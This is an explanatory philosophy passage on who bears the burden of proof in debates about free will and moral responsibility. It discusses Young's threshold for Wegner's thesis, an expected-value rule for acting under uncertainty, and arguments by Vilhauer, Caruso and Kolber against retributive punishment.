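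Someone can be neutral about how decisions happen without being neutral about responsibility. A compatibilist can have no opinion about whether Ruth's choice was determined and still think she is to blame for taking the milk. This is harder for an incompatibilist who thinks free will requires some choices to be undetermined, because doubting that any choices are undetermined means doubting free will too.

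In *Responsibility First*, Bernáth and Paár argue that some people may reasonably refuse to suspend belief in moral responsibility. They start with a simple argument. Anyone who says that we *ought* to suspend belief is claiming that there are obligations. If obligations exist only where people are morally responsible, then anyone who gives this advice presupposes the responsibility they are asking us to doubt. Bernáth and Paár admit that this argument isn't enough as it stands, and concentrate on people who rationally believe that they can ignore any obligation that isn't suitably connected to morality.

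The advice to suspend belief has no force for such people unless moral responsibility exists. At most, this means that nobody can criticise them for believing in moral responsibility. Ruth could be free to ignore the advice and still be wrong about responsibility, just as her guess about the tea leaves could be wrong even though nobody has to correct it.

### What each side owes

Even if everyone agreed that determinists had failed to meet their burden of proof, this wouldn't prove that anyone has free will. Determinism might be true without our being able to show it, and if it is false, the undetermined events might all occur in distant stars. Nor would the failure weaken the arguments of sceptics like Strawson and Pereboom, who don't rely on determinism.

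A defender of unconscious free will also has a burden of proof. If she says that Ruth freely decided in her sleep to move out, she needs evidence that the process in Ruth's brain responded to Ruth's reasons, and usually nobody has such evidence about a particular night. She also needs an argument that responding to reasons is enough for freedom when the person isn't aware of anything.

| Assertion | What the person who makes it owes |
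|---|---|
| Every event is determined | Evidence about the whole physical world |
| Some human choices are free because they are undetermined | Evidence that nothing settles those choices, and an account of why they aren't just luck |
| Determinism would rule out free will | An argument, such as the consequence argument |
| Conscious intentions never cause actions | Experiments that change people's intentions in many kinds of action and leave the actions unchanged |
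| People can decide freely without being conscious of deciding | Evidence that the unconscious process responds to their reasons, and an argument that this is enough |

### Young's threshold

The psychologist Michael Young thought Wegner needed more evidence than scientists usually do. In *The short- and long-term consequences of believing an illusion* (2004), a commentary on Wegner's book, he argued that wide acceptance of its thesis would have serious consequences for society and religion, so "the threshold of evidence needs to be correspondingly high". He worried that people would blame their surroundings for whatever they did wrong. He also pointed out that cases in which the feeling of will misleads people can't prove that it always does.

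William Edwards expressed a similar thought in a defence of free will that Coyne criticised. Edwards argued that a professional gambler should bet on free will, because so much about the universe is unknown and the potential gain is so large. Coyne was "almost insulted" by the suggestion that people should believe something without evidence because believing it has good effects. Coyne is right that the effects of a belief don't make it more likely to be true. If a doctor tells Ruth that she is ill, the news may ruin her year, but that doesn't affect whether the diagnosis is correct.

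Stakes do matter to what people should *do*. Suppose acting on a claim would bring a benefit B if the claim is true and a cost C if it is false, and that doing nothing would bring neither. If p is the probability that the claim is true, acting is worthwhile on average only if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that

p > C / (B + C).

p has to be above 50 per cent if the harm from a mistake equals the benefit, and above 95 per cent if the harm is nineteen times the benefit.

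So Young's demand makes more sense as a condition for using Wegner's thesis to change courts or schools, where a mistake could do serious harm, than as a rule about what a psychologist may conclude from an experiment. Even for practical decisions, the size of C is uncertain. Some well-known studies found that people became less helpful or more aggressive when their belief in free will was weaker, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says there is "a large question mark" over whether those results replicate.

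Young was also aiming at the claim that free will is an illusion. Wegner most consistently defended a different claim, that the feeling of will doesn't directly reveal what caused an action. This claim has much milder consequences and needs no special threshold of proof. Wegner thought his theory helped to explain how people come to feel responsible, and he denied that it abolished responsibility.

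### Punishment and reasonable doubt

The philosophers Benjamin Vilhauer and Gregg Caruso also appeal to the stakes, but they place the burden on people who believe in free will. Their target is retributive punishment, which makes wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it, whether or not it does any good. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who deliberately inflicts serious harm must justify it to a high standard, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt.
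2. Retributive punishment inflicts serious harm, and its justification depends on offenders' having free will.
3. It is reasonable to doubt that they have free will.
4. So retributive punishment is unjustified, even if people do in fact have free will.

The argument doesn't require determinism or any other proof that free will is an illusion, and it can use evidence too weak to establish a conclusion. Wegner's findings could contribute to a reasonable doubt in the case of a sudden, impulsive act, even though they don't prove that conscious intentions have no effect on what we do. They would contribute much less in the case of a burglar who had planned the job for a month, because the evidence against conscious will is weakest for planned actions.

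The legal scholar Adam Kolber makes the problem worse for retributivists by listing what else they have to believe. Besides thinking that the defendant has free will, they must think that he is guilty, that the sentence is in proportion to the crime and that it is right to make offenders suffer at all. If a judge is 90 per cent sure of each of these four beliefs, and they are independent, she can be only 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, sure that all four are true. To be 95 per cent sure of all four, she would need to be nearly 99 per cent sure of each. The beliefs probably aren't independent, which could make the combined figure higher, but it can't exceed the figure for the least certain belief.

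*What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?*, a reply to Kolber, questions whether retributivists need to be as certain as Kolber claims. Kolber relies heavily on the standard of proof in criminal trials, but that standard applies to whether the defendant committed the crime. Nobody asks jurors to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that free will exists. Extending the standard to the philosophy behind the whole system requires a further argument.

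A good argument for extending the standard is that a person imprisoned undeservedly suffers just as much whether the mistake was about fingerprints or about free will. But the extended standard is very demanding. Philosophers disagree about nearly every principle that could justify harming someone, so if their disagreement always creates reasonable doubt, it threatens the alternatives to retribution as well. Caruso would replace retribution with a system modelled on public health, in which the state detains dangerous offenders for roughly the same reason it quarantines people with infectious diseases. Detention is also a serious harm, and critics have argued that it should meet the same standard. Caruso can answer that the right to protect people from danger is much less controversial than the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. That is true, but predictions about which offenders are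 dangerous are often uncertain.

Young's demand and the argument about punishment can both be right, because they concern different actions. The evidence may be too weak to justify teaching everyone that free will is an illusion, and also too weak to justify locking people up solely because they deserve it. If the burden of proof is based on harm, it falls on whoever proposes to do the harm, whichever side of the debate they are on.

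The burden of proof also gets lighter as the harm gets smaller. Vilhauer thinks that seriously harmful blame is justified only if nobody can reasonably doubt that the person acted freely, while harmless praise is justified as long as there is reasonable doubt that she didn't act freely. If Ruth buys her flatmate a new carton of milk, her flatmate can thank her without settling the question of free will.
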